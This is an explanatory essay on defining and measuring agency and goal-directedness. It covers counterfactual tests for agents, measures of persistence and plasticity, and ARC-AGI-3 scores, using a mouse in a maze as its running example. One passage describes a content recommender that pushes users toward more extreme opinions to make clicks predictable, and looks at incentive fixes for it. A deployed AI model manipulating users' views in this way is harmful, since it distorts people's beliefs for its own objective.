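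This is a good argument against tables, but a world model is not the only compact alternative. A rule like "take the bus if it's raining, unless the buses are late" depends on the right facts without predicting anyone's journey. Chapman's Blockhead copied stacks of blocks with a small circuit and no predictions. To conclude that a widely adaptable system must be a planner, one would also have to show that no compact set of rules does well enough across the situations that matter.

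### The agent structure problem

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked a general form of this question, which is when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internals. This is now known as the agent structure problem. "Agent-like internals" usually means the parts of a model-based agent: a world model, a representation of what the agent values, and a planner.

In 2024 a small group of researchers sketched what an answer might look like. Take a large class of possible programs and run each one in many environments. Discard those that perform poorly, and also those that are too long. Then ask what the remaining programs look like inside. The group hoped to find a function ε such that every remaining program π satisfies

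- struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, ℓ)

Here struct(π) is the program's degree of agent structure, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent, t is the length of the test, δ is the permitted shortfall from ideal performance, and ℓ is the maximum program length. Ideally, ε would approach zero as t grows and δ shrinks.

The limit on length is meant to exclude lookup tables, which get longer as the test gets longer, while a planner's program can stay the same size. If the limit is too strict, it also excludes the ideal agent.

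This is a research plan, not a theorem. The group had not defined struct, and they accepted that some programs might perform perfectly in the limit without any agent structure. They also showed that the idea fails when the environments are too similar. In their example, every environment is a maze without loops, so a program can always get out by following the left-hand wall, without a model or a plan.

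The mouse's world has the same weakness. Suppose the mouse can always see p, q and the value of the cheese, and any of them may change. A very short program can make the best choice every time. It counts how many of the statements "p is below one half", "q is below one half" and "the cheese is harmful" are true, and goes right if the count is even. This program makes the same choices as the planning mouse in every row of the earlier table, including the one where cheese is harmful. A limit on length wouldn't exclude it, because it is shorter than the planner.

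It would fail at deeper goals, because the either-or goals require the mouse to know roughly how large p is, not just whether p is above one half. A mouse could still store a threshold for each number of attempts, but the list would get longer with every new kind of goal, while the planner could keep using its single estimate of p. This is the best reason to expect that wide adaptation and a limit on length together favour planners.

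Limits on time, by contrast, favor stored responses, which are ready at once, while a planner needs time to work out each action. Animals and AI systems have limited storage and time, so even if someone proved that short programs have to plan, we wouldn't know how far the result applied to them. A system that has to act quickly may do best with a mixture of stored responses and planning, and a test of how widely it adapts wouldn't show how much it relies on each.

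## The counterfactual test for agency

Systems that adapt widely may plan, follow stored responses or mix the two, and their behaviour often doesn't show which. One alternative is to ask whether a system acts for the sake of the results, regardless of how it works inside. Kenton and colleagues do this with a counterfactual test, defining an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. Theirs is the strongest argument for treating adaptation as the mark of agency, because it explains how having a goal differs from merely producing a good result.

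### The rock and the firm

Suppose a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as any agent could. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size and the water would flow around it.

A firm that sets its price to maximise profit may also have found the best possible price. If its customers started to care more about price, and the firm found out, it would probably charge a different amount. The firm chose its price for the effect on profit, whereas the rock's size has nothing to do with the water.

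Watching the two won't reveal this difference, because both already do the best thing. Kenton and colleagues use this point against a 2018 definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which counts a system as an agent if naming its objective shortens the description of its behaviour. The rock could count as an agent under this definition, since "it minimises the flow" fits everything it does. The definition also works poorly for very simple choices. "Goes right" fully describes the mouse with the fixed habit, and "seeks cheese" is no shorter.

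### Changing how the world works

To turn the definition into an experiment, Kenton and colleagues divide variables into two kinds. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion. For the mouse, these are its choice (D), its position after any slip (X), and whether it gets the cheese (U). D affects X, and X affects U.

Each of these variables also has a mechanism variable, which describes how that variable depends on the others. The mechanism of X is p, the chance that the mouse ends up where it aimed. The mechanism of U is q, the chance that the cheese is on the right. The mechanism of D is the mouse's policy.

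If a tester picks up the mouse once, after it has chosen, and puts it in the left square, she changes X on that trial but not p. The mouse couldn't have prepared for this, so its policy stays the same and she learns nothing about its reasons. If she instead permanently makes the ice more slippery, she changes p. This is a mechanism intervention, provided the mouse can learn of the change and revise its policy.

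If the tester can run many trials, she doesn't have to explain anything to the mouse. She makes the same change on every trial, waits until the mouse's behaviour has settled, and then records how often it goes each way. These frequencies estimate the mouse's policy, though measuring it exactly would take infinitely many trials.

She can then look for agents as follows:

1. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, change one of the two and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow to it from the variable that changed. Repeat this for every pair, in both directions.
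2. For each arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V, check whether the response persists when W no longer affects anything else, and whether it disappears when V no longer affects anything else. If both are true, the arrow is a "terminal edge".
3. Wherever there is a terminal edge, label V a decision and W a utility, which is something a decision aims at. Decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect belong to the same agent.

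If the response persists when W has no further effects, the system cares about W for its own sake. If the response disappears when V has no effects, the system was adjusting V for its effects. The tester has to remove these effects by mechanism interventions too, so that the system can take the removal into account.

### Testing the mice

The planning mouse gains (2p − 1)(2q − 1) by going right instead of left. The tester finds the following:

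- With p held at 0.75, moving q from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the gain from 0.40 to −0.40. The mouse switches to the left, so there is an arrow from q to its policy.
- With q held at 0.9, lowering p from 0.75 to 0.25 has the same effect, so there is an arrow from p to its policy.
- With p at one half, the mouse's position doesn't depend on its choice. The gain is zero whatever q is, and the mouse stops responding to q. Nothing else in the model depends on whether it gets the cheese, so the arrow from q is terminal.
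- With q at one half, getting the cheese doesn't depend on the mouse's position. The gain is zero whatever p is, and the mouse stops responding to p. The arrow from p isn't terminal.

The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, getting the cheese is its utility, and its position is only a means. The tester inferred this from the mouse's responses, without assuming that it wanted cheese.

The mouse with the fixed habit follows the same policy whatever happens, so it doesn't count as an agent under the test, at least if the tester ignores the breeding that gave it the habit.

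The mouse that switches after every failure ends up going right on 70% of trials in the original world. This falls to 30% if either the cheese moves or the ice gets worse, and to 50% if p or q is one half. The tester therefore draws the same arrows as for the planning mouse, so the test counts this mouse as an agent with the same goal, even though it has no world model.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that approaches like this one describe agents from outside, and argues that predicting a system's behaviour is different from explaining the mechanism that starts its actions. The objection is partly unfair to Kenton and colleagues, whose test relies on interventions and not just on prediction. But two mice with very different insides get the same diagram, so anyone who thinks agency depends on how an action starts will need another test.

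The learning mouse, which counts where the cheese has appeared, follows the cheese from one side to the other, so there is an arrow from q to its policy. But it keeps following the cheese when p is one half and its choice makes no difference, so the arrow isn't terminal and, under the test, the mouse makes no decision. It adapts very well to changes in where the cheese is, but it doesn't respond to what its own choice achieves. Counterfactual adaptation is therefore more demanding than adaptation in the everyday sense.

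### Actors and critics

Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts. A "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose an action. If the mouse worked like this, its critic would learn to estimate 0.70 for going right and 0.30 for going left, and its actor would go right.

Kenton and colleagues model the two parts as having different aims. If Q(A) is the critic's estimate for the chosen action A, and R is the reward that follows:

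- the actor maximises Y = Q(A)
- the critic maximises W = −(R − Y)²

The actor aims for a high estimate and the critic for an accurate one. Suppose the cheese moves to the left but the tester holds the critic's estimates fixed. The actor keeps going right, because the estimate for right is still higher, at 0.70. If the tester lets the critic learn, its estimates change to 0.30 for right and 0.70 for left, and the actor goes left. The arrows run from the world to the critic and from the critic to the actor, but not directly from the world to the actor. The test therefore finds two agents, and neither has getting the cheese as its utility.

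This helped with a puzzle Paul Christiano raised in 2019. He pointed out that one could reasonably draw a diagram of such a system with the critic as the only agent. The usual rules for reading incentives off a diagram then imply that the system isn't trying to influence its reward, which is clearly false. According to Kenton and colleagues, the mistake is leaving out the actor's agency. A coarser diagram, without the estimates or the accuracy score, is also correct and has a single agent that chooses actions to get reward.

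Roman Leventov, commenting on the post announcing the paper, thought that even the detailed model should have one agent, with the critic as part of the mechanism behind the actor's decision. In the same discussion, Kenton wrote that he expected the presence of some agency, but not the number of agents, to stay the same when the level of detail changes. He had no results on this yet.

The test can also help show whether a system aims at one of its side effects. A content recommender may push its users towards more extreme opinions, which make their clicks easier to predict. Tom Everitt and others had suggested rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. Kenton and colleagues found that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If developers fit it to data on past users' behavior,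 a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to its influence on opinions. The original diagram doesn't show this because it has no arrows between mechanisms.

### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every decision and utility correctly, and assigns them to the right agents, under these assumptions:

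- Whatever mechanisms the tester sets, each agent adopts the best policy for them. This means that it also has to know about the changes.
- An agent with several equally good policies chooses between them by a fixed order of preference.
- Terminal edges lead only to the mechanisms of decisions.
- The tester can make any variable depend on its causes in any way she likes.
- Each agent has at least one decision that leads to one of its utilities, and the decisions and utilities of different agents form separate groups.

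The assumption about terminal edges nearly restates the definition. The theorem therefore shows that this experiment would identify agents if agents are the things that adapt for the sake of their effects, but it doesn't show that this definition captures agency.

The test's result also depends on the rule about equally good policies. A planning mouse might go to the side with the cheese whenever its choice makes no difference. It would then still follow the cheese when p is one half, so the test would detect no decision in either mouse. But if p fell to 0.25, the planning mouse would reverse its choice, unlike the learning mouse.

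Kenton and colleagues give two examples that break the assumption about separate groups. In one, a robot helps a human and both have the same utility, so the procedure treats them as a single agent. In the other, the first person's choice affects only the second person's payoff, and the second person's choice affects the first person's payoff. The first person could still choose a policy because of how the second will respond, but the procedure doesn't identify this as a decision. Many favours and threats work this way, so this is a serious gap for social behaviour.

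A weaker result requires fewer assumptions. The procedure will find a decision if the model includes the decision's goal or a means to it, the goal matters enough to shape the policy, and the tester can make a change that alters the best policy and that the agent can respond to. But under these assumptions alone, the procedure may also find decisions where there are none.

### Four grades of adaptation

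An arrow is either present or absent, so the test gives a yes or a no. But four of the eight dimensions of agency from MacDermott and colleagues measure adaptation by degree: speed, effectiveness, robustness to changes in the environment, and retargetability to new goals. They think effectiveness can be judged by comparing how well the system performs with and without the intervention. They regard adaptation as the most important feature of goal-directed agents, and also use it to measure another dimension, coherence. They suggest identifying the goal behind each decision from the changes that decision adapts to, then measuring how similar these goals are across decisions.

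A human ranks above a fish on these dimensions, and a fish above a thermostat, but some comparisons are harder. AlphaGo, for example, is more coherent than a human but has far fewer options. MacDermott and colleagues leave open whether the dimensions are independent and how to combine them.

The three mice show how the grades can conflict. Suppose there is no sign when the cheese moves or the ice changes, and the planning mouse estimates p and q from its last 20 trials. The planning mouse does find out if the cheese becomes harmful.

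| | Fixed habit | Switches after failure | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed: trials needed to adjust after the cheese moves left | never adjusts | 1 | about 10 |
| Effectiveness: success rate after adjusting | 0.30 | 0.58 | about 0.70 |
| Robustness: copes with the cheese moving | no | yes | yes |
| Robustness: copes with worse ice | no | yes | yes |
| Retargetability: avoids cheese that has become harmful | no | no | yes |

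The switching mouse adapts fastest. Whichever side it chose on the first trial after the move, it has a 70% chance of going left on the next one, and that chance never improves. The planning mouse goes the wrong way for about ten trials while old sightings drop out of its memory, but then it does better. By about the 32nd trial it has caught up in total cheese. So which mouse adapts better depends on how long the tester watches. It also depends on how the mice learn of the move, because with a sign in the middle square the planning mouse would go left on the first trial and be the fastest too.

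Robustness and retargetability can also rank two agents differently. A planning mouse whose estimate of p never changes can't cope with worse ice, but it will avoid harmful cheese as soon as it knows about the harm. The switching mouse copes with the ice but keeps pursuing the harmful cheese. The proposal doesn't include a way to weigh a change in the world against a change in the goal, so it can't determine which mouse adapts more.

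Comparing effectiveness before and after the cheese moves makes a mouse that tosses a coin look perfectly adaptive, because it succeeds 50% of the time in both cases. MacDermott and colleagues mention worst-case regret as a common measure of performance. On this measure, where lower is better, the coin-tosser (0.20) correctly ranks below the switching mouse (0.12). But it also ranks above the fixed habit (0.40), although neither adapts.

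### Ignorance and mistakes

A firm that hasn't heard about its customers' new attitude will keep its old price, and so will look like the rock. Kenton and colleagues therefore expect the firm to adapt only if it is made aware of the change. The test needs some condition like this, but the condition makes a failed test hard to interpret, because the system may have no goal or may not know that anything has changed.

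The tester also has to keep the system as it is and inform it only in ways it can already take in. Otherwise, someone could excuse every failure as ignorance, and say that even the rock would have been bigger if it had known about the pipe. People are easy to test because one can tell them what has changed. For a mouse, Kenton and colleagues rely on repeated trials, which give it a chance to learn. But more trials won't help a mouse that can't tell whether it slipped and can't remember which choices worked.

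A better safeguard is to check separately whether the system has registered the change. In the devaluation experiments, researchers did this by confirming that the rats had acquired an aversion to the food. If a rat refuses the food but keeps pressing the lever for it, ignorance of the food's new value can't explain the pressing. This check works only for systems that can show what they know in more than one way, so it can't be used on a thermostat.

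Real agents also make mistakes, whereas the theorem assumes they always find the best policy. A novice chess player may want to win as much as a master but not see that a small rule change calls for a different opening. The procedure can still find the novice's goal if the tester also tries larger changes, since one clear response is enough to draw an arrow. The switching mouse never follows the best policy either, and the procedure still gives it the right diagram.

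But because one response is enough, the test doesn't distinguish weak agents from strong ones. A mouse that plans on one trial in a hundred and otherwise goes right out of habit gets the same arrows as one that always plans, provided the tester runs enough trials to detect the planning. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise the procedure for giving only a yes or no and for requiring someone to label mechanism variables by hand. Two of them had also worked on *Discovering Agents*.

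### Choosing the variables

Ryan Carey, who had worked with Everitt on agents' incentives, commented on the post by Kenton and colleagues. He said the definition works well on a diagram that already separates mechanisms from other variables, but a physical system doesn't come with such labels. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and how accurate an ant's belief about a coming fight must be before we can say the ant fights to save its queen. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and thought the clear definition mainly showed how hard it is to identify agents.

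Everitt agreed that the method relies on this division, but replied that repeated games provide a natural one. If someone plays the same slot machine many times, her choices and winnings belong to particular rounds, so they are object-level variables. The machine's odds and her way of choosing carry over between rounds, so they are mechanisms. He also replied that Carey's examples, reflexes and ants, may inherit their agency from evolution.

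The reply works best when policies change slowly. Leventov objected that people can change a policy after a single event, and that others may anticipate this. If a customer decides never to return to a shop after one rude remark, the remark is part of a single visit, but it changes the policy for all later visits. In such cases the observer has to choose where to draw the line between the two kinds of variable. Whether a frozen network has changed its policy also depends on that choice.

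Even with the labels settled, the result depends on which variables the tester includes. Suppose she records the mouse's choice and position but leaves out the cheese. The policy responds to p, but only while the choice affects the position. Nothing in her model comes after the position, so she labels it the utility and concludes that the mouse wants to be on the right. If she leaves out the choice instead, she labels the position the decision.

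Kenton and colleagues give a similar example, in which a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. In the full model, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if it leaves out the readings. They accept this result and point out that each description is reasonable in its own context. One can say that someone made the thermometer to get correct readings, or chose the blueprint to get the right kind of thermometer.

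Kenton and colleagues advise including the aspects of the world that the tester cares about, and using only variables that she knows how to measure and change. This is hard to do for mechanisms, and the number of experiments also grows quickly as variables are added. For n variables with two possible values each, the basic procedure may need n(n − 1) × 2^(n − 2) comparisons just to draw the arrows. That is 480 for the mouse's six variables and about 135,000 for the twelve in the actor-critic model. Kenton and colleagues mention more efficient methods, which usually need further assumptions.

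Everitt said in the discussion that this didn't worry him much. He values the experiment mainly because someone could run it in principle, which forces people to say exactly what they mean when they claim that a system has a goal. The actor-critic example supports his view, since no one had to run a trial to find the missing agent.

This defence is less convincing for claims about what a system ultimately wants. A tester who adds the cheese to her model will find that the mouse's position was only a means. If she then adds the mouse's energy reserves, the cheese may turn out to be a means too. The procedure has no rule for when to stop adding variables.

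## Attempts to put a number on adaptation

The counterfactual test gives only a yes or a no, and the four grades of adaptation have no common unit. Biologists, computer scientists and benchmark designers have proposed numerical measures, and the three mice are simple enough that we can calculate most of these measures by hand.

### Persistence and plasticity

In the mid-20th century, several philosophers tried to identify goal-directed systems by the paths they take. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) traces the idea to Sommerhoff, who argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must be able to modify its behaviour to reach its target, and to Braithwaite, who proposed in 1953 that it must reach the goal in a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel later used two properties, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance,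 and plasticity is the tendency to find a course to the goal from many starting points. A homing torpedo has both properties. If the sound of passing whales draws it off course, it turns back towards the target ship once they have gone, and it finds the ship whether the crew launches it from the south or the west.

A ball in a bowl also has both. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back if someone pushes it away. Few people would say the ball is trying to get there. Nagel replied that a goal-directed system needs an internal mechanism whose parts respond to each other, which the ball lacks. When the target ship moves, the sound reaching the torpedo changes, and the torpedo's parts respond by turning the rudder until the torpedo is back on course.

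This reply excludes the ball, but the definition is then no longer purely behavioural. Another problem is that Nagel required the system to be able to adjust itself so as to achieve the goal. The philosopher Douglas Ehring objected in 1984 that people pursue impossible goals too. Israel Scheffler had raised a similar problem in 1959 for accounts based on feedback from the goal, since someone looking for the Holy Grail gets no signal from it if it doesn't exist.

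A more recent proposal, in Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, adds conditions on how an action starts and ends. A system must initiate an action in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances along the way, and finish appropriately, by registering success, persisting or giving up. The ball only compensates for disturbances, and only in a loose sense.

Lee and McShea put the search for a definition aside and measured the two properties in systems that most people already call goal-directed. Their formula for persistence is

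- P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is how many of them bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the share that would do so if it moved at random. P is 0 for a random mover and 1 for one that always moves closer. For plasticity, they plot the length of the path against the starting distance, fit a straight line with slope S, and calculate

- Q = 1/S

A system that always goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1, and so a plasticity of 1.

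Lee and McShea tried both formulas on recordings of *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a channel where the concentration of a chemical that attracts them rose steadily towards one end. About 52% of the half-second moves went the right way, compared with 50% by chance, so persistence was about 0.04 along most of the channel. Plasticity was 0.71 when Lee and McShea chose one line across the channel as the goal, and 0.50 when they chose another line further up.

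A search by touch gave quite different values. In 40 searches, a person moved one finger along the lines of a grid on a metal plate to find a heat source that the experimenters had hidden underneath. The grid affects how often a random move is good. Between one and two units from the source, 65% of the person's moves were good, compared with 38% expected from random moves, so persistence there was (0.654 − 0.379)/(1 − 0.379) = 0.44. Persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48 within about four units of the source, where the person could usually feel the heat, and mostly below 0.26 further out. Plasticity was only 0.18.

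Lee and McShea warn against concluding that the bacterium is more plastic than the person, because the settings were so different. They do conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. They illustrate the second point with two imaginary people. One always works towards the goal but in tiny zigzags, which gives high persistence and low plasticity. The other mostly wanders but occasionally heads straight for the goal in a long burst.

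The imaginary people illustrate the point better than the bacteria do. If a walker on a line takes equal steps and has the same persistence P everywhere, each step brings it closer by a fraction P of the step's length on average. Its path is then 1/P times its starting distance on average, so Q equals P. A persistence of 0.04 would make the path 25 times the starting distance, but the slope for the bacteria was 1.4. Part of the gap may come from bacteria swimming for longer stretches when the concentration is rising. But Lee and McShea also counted only the paths that reached the goal line while the bacterium was being recorded, which removes the longest paths. This filter seems likely to flatten the line and raise plasticity, because a bacterium that starts further away is more likely to run out of time, although Lee and McShea saw no reason to expect a systematic effect on the slope. The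 filter didn't affect the imaginary people, who always continued until they reached the source.

The ball is still a problem for these measures. In a bowl of honey, where it can't roll past the bottom, every move takes it closer by the shortest route, so it scores 1 on both. Lee and McShea accept this sort of result, since they don't claim that any score shows whether a system is goal-directed. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes the mid-century debate about apparent goal-directedness in living things from a later one about whether animals other than humans can behave in a goal-directed way. Persistence and plasticity belong to the first debate. A rat that presses a lever out of habit could score as well on them as a rat that presses it because it wants the food.

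In the mouse example, a move is good if it takes the mouse to the cheese, and the chance level is 50%. The mouse with the fixed habit succeeds on 70% of trials, so its persistence is 0.40. The mouse that switches after every failure succeeds on 58% and has a persistence of 0.16. When the cheese moves to the left, the first mouse's persistence drops to −0.40, which Lee and McShea would treat as zero, while the second's stays at 0.16. Plasticity can't be calculated here because every trial starts at the same distance from the cheese.

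### How far observations shape actions

"Plasticity" has another meaning in a measure that needs no goal at all. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define it as the amount of influence that a system's observations have on its actions. They measure this in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. For a whole run in which each action comes before the observation that follows it, the definition amounts to

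- plasticity = max_e Σ_i [ H(A_i | earlier actions) − H(A_i | earlier actions and observations) ]

Here A_i is the system's action on trial i, and H is entropy, which measures how uncertain an observer would be about that action. The difference is how much the observer's uncertainty falls when they learn what the system has seen. The maximum is over a chosen set of environments e, which may contain only one.

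The fixed mouse has zero plasticity in every environment, because its next choice is already certain. In the original world, an observer who has seen only the switching mouse's past choices can at best give it a 0.7 probability of going right next, which leaves an entropy of 0.88 bits. An observer who also knows whether it got the cheese can predict its next choice exactly. The switching mouse's plasticity is therefore 0.88 bits per trial, out of a possible 1.

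This measures responsiveness exactly and needs very few assumptions about the system, but it doesn't measure whether the response does any good. Suppose a perverse mouse leaves a side whenever it finds cheese there and stays whenever it doesn't. It goes to the right on 30% of trials and finds cheese on 42%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Its plasticity is also 0.88 bits. If q is one half, so that neither side is better, the switching mouse reaches the maximum of 1 bit, although nothing it could learn would help it.

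The planning mouse has the opposite result. While the sign in the middle square stays the same, the mouse always goes right and its plasticity is zero. If the sign changed at random before every trial, the mouse would follow it and score 1 bit. A mouse born with the rule "go to the lit side" would also score 1 bit if the lamp changed at random. The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of environments. Abel and colleagues intend this, since they regard plasticity as a capacity relative to a set of possible worlds. They suggest generating that set by varying a basic environment.

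#### Plasticity and empowerment

Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures how much a system's actions influence its later observations. A car with a full tank gives its driver more empowerment than one with an empty tank, because the driver can bring about more outcomes. Plasticity measures influence in the other direction, from observations to later actions. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker and each is the other's environment, Alice's empowerment equals Bob's plasticity.

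They also prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same stretch of time can't add up to more than a limit, which depends on the number of possible actions and observations. With two actions and two observations, the limit is about one bit per trial. Their example is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light flickers at random, so the mouse gets as much new information as possible. At the other end, the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse learns nothing new from watching it. In the rooms between, the more the mouse controls the light, the less it learns from it. The limit applies only within a single stretch, so an agent could learn for a while and then act on what it has learned.

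If agency is the capacity to steer outcomes, this counts against treating more adaptation as more agency. If a system's every action over some period depends on what it has just seen, the system has no influence of its own during that period. Abel and colleagues suggest that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment, but they leave a full defence for later work.

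The suggestion works poorly for systems that never act at random. The switching mouse's choices follow entirely from its starting choice and its observations, so to an observer who knows these, the choices provide no further information about what comes next, and the mouse's own empowerment is zero. The same is true of any planner that always makes the same choice after the same history, yet it would be odd to deny on those grounds that a planner is an agent. One can avoid this problem by calculating the highest empowerment that any policy could achieve in the same position, which for the mouse is 0.12 bits per trial. But that number depends only on the mouse's body and surroundings, so it is the same for all three mice.

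Plasticity has a matching difficulty with worlds that contain no randomness. Suppose the mouse never slips and the cheese is always on the right. A switching mouse that starts by going left finds nothing, changes sides and gets cheese on every later trial. The mouse has zero plasticity, even though this looks like successful adaptation, because anyone who knows this world can deduce what the mouse saw from what it did. Adding a second world where the cheese is always on the left doesn't help, because the definition takes the larger of the two worlds' values and both are zero. Only a world that begins with a random choice of side gives a positive value.

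Abel and colleagues acknowledge that plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment, and answer that such an environment could not have turned out differently. They also describe variants that measure how much observations influence a system's memory or its choice among policies. A system with limited memory can find a deterministic world unpredictable, which would make its plasticity positive. To use the policy variant, someone must first choose the policies, and the result would depend on that choice, as does whether a frozen network has "changed its policy". When they wrote, nobody had an efficient way to estimate any of these quantities for a complex system, and they list finding one as future work.

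### Efficiency in acquiring skill

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence that does take success into account. His objection to ordinary tests was that a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a task, either by building in knowledge of it or by supplying enough practice. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

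- difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

so a system gets more credit for reaching a skill if the task is further from what it already knew and if it needed less practice. The full definition also weights the tasks and the levels of skill.

On this definition, the mouse with the fixed habit has no intelligence in its world, however much cheese it gets, because breeding supplied all its skill and it acquires none. Chollet defined prior knowledge and difficulty by the lengths of the shortest programs that would do certain jobs. No general procedure can calculate these lengths, so anyone who wants to measure intelligence this way has to use a substitute for them.

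#### The games of ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests based on Chollet's ideas, released such a stand-in, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It replaces the static puzzles of earlier versions with games that no player has seen before. The designers wanted it to test exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which was written shortly before the release.

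Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the actions do, which object they control and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones into harder puzzles, so a player who has understood a game can reuse that knowledge. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games with 183 levels in total. The foundation also reserves 55 games for its own tests and 55 for a competition, so that developers can't prepare for them directly.

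The score compares how many actions a system takes with how many a human needed on first playing the game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, gives two reasons why a system spends actions: to find out how the game works, and to carry out a plan. Counting every action covers both. If h is the human number for a level and a is the system's, the system's score for completing that level is

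- (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%

The system scores zero on any level it doesn't complete. Each game gets a score from 0% to 100%, with later levels counting for more, and the final score is the average over games.

Squaring increases the penalty for wasted actions. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Restarting a level also counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

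Suppose the mouse plays a game like this with two equally weighted levels. The cheese is usually on the right in the first level and on the left in the second, and each level ends when the mouse has found ten pieces. The standard is a mouse that already knows the better side and needs about 14.3 trials per level. The switching mouse needs about 17.2 trials for each level and scores 69%. The fixed mouse scores 100% on the first level but needs 33.3 trials for the second and scores 18% there, for an average of 59%. A planning mouse that reads the side off a sign scores 100%.

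So the fixed mouse, which learns nothing, scores only ten points below a mouse that adapts, because its inborn habit happened to suit one of the two levels. Hidden games reduce this kind of luck but can't remove it, because a system may start with knowledge that helps in games generally.

#### From under 1% to nearly 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, humans could solve every environment, and the best score by a leading AI model was below 1%. The first version of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper gave 0.37% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the April revision gave 0.50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). On 3 September, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

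The scores for Astra differ because the foundation ran it in two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model the state of the game, controls what the model keeps from earlier steps and turns its output into actions. The foundation's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the foundation treats Astra's score in it, 62.7%, as the figure to compare with others. The other harness, Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

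Squaring may make the gap look larger than it is. If Astra finished every level at a uniform pace, 62.7% would mean it took about 26% more actions than the human standard, and 99.9% almost exactly the human number. If it failed some levels in the Standard harness, the gap would be more serious. We can't tell from the totals alone which of these happened.

Either way, the same model adapted better when different software managed its memory. Suppose the learning mouse keeps its count of sightings on a slate outside its head, and someone wipes the slate after every trial. The mouse then always goes right, and succeeds 30% of the time where the cheese is usually on the left. If nobody wipes the slate, it soon switches to the left and succeeds 70% of the time. The mouse itself is the same in both cases, so it makes little sense to ask how well it adapts without mentioning the slate. Similarly,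 62.7% and 99.9% are scores for two systems, each consisting of Astra and a harness.

This doesn't settle how much of the adaptation comes from the model and how much from the harness. The lower score may underestimate Astra because the Standard harness discarded information that the model could have used, or the higher score may overestimate it because OpenAI's features did work that the model can't do. On Chollet's definition, knowledge about such games that developers build into the harness counts as prior knowledge, which should reduce the score, while a general method of summarising a long history is more like a better memory. To separate these effects, researchers would have to hold the model fixed and vary one feature of the harness at a time. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* has a design of this kind, with four agent set-ups running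 on the same two OpenAI models.

The conditions of a run can matter as much as the harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) distinguishes between competition entries, which have nine hours on one graphics processor with no internet connection, and systems that use the largest commercial models to play the public games with no time limit. Its subtitle also argues that perception, not planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. If so, some of the improvement since March could come from models getting better at recognizing objects in a grid of numbers, which would raise their scores even if they learned no faster from experience.

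The most serious objection, which comes from Chollet's own definition, is that the scoring rule counts only what a system does during the game and ignores how many similar games it met in training. A system that practised on a million of them gets the same credit per action as one that had never seen a game. To address this, the foundation keeps its test games hidden, which stops developers from training on the answers but not on games of the same general type. The rule also ignores the years of experience with objects and video games that human players bring.

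The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is strong evidence that these systems now adapt far better to unfamiliar games of this sort. It is weaker evidence that they acquire skill efficiently in Chollet's sense, because nobody outside the companies knows how much prior knowledge and training experience the systems had. OpenAI described the benchmark as saturated, while the foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra had reached general intelligence.

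### Scores that leave adaptation out

Some researchers, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance, measure goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts what a system already does. They don't ask whether the system would change its behavior if its circumstances changed.

#### Agents and devices

Laurent Orseau and colleagues took this approach in *Agents and Devices* (2018). The rock in the pipe is a counterexample to their definition. An observer compares two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour, that it is a "device", which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or that it is an "agent", which usually picks the best action for some goal but sometimes acts at random. The observer gives simpler goals a higher prior probability, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024)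 points out that Orseau and colleagues tested this only in small grid worlds.

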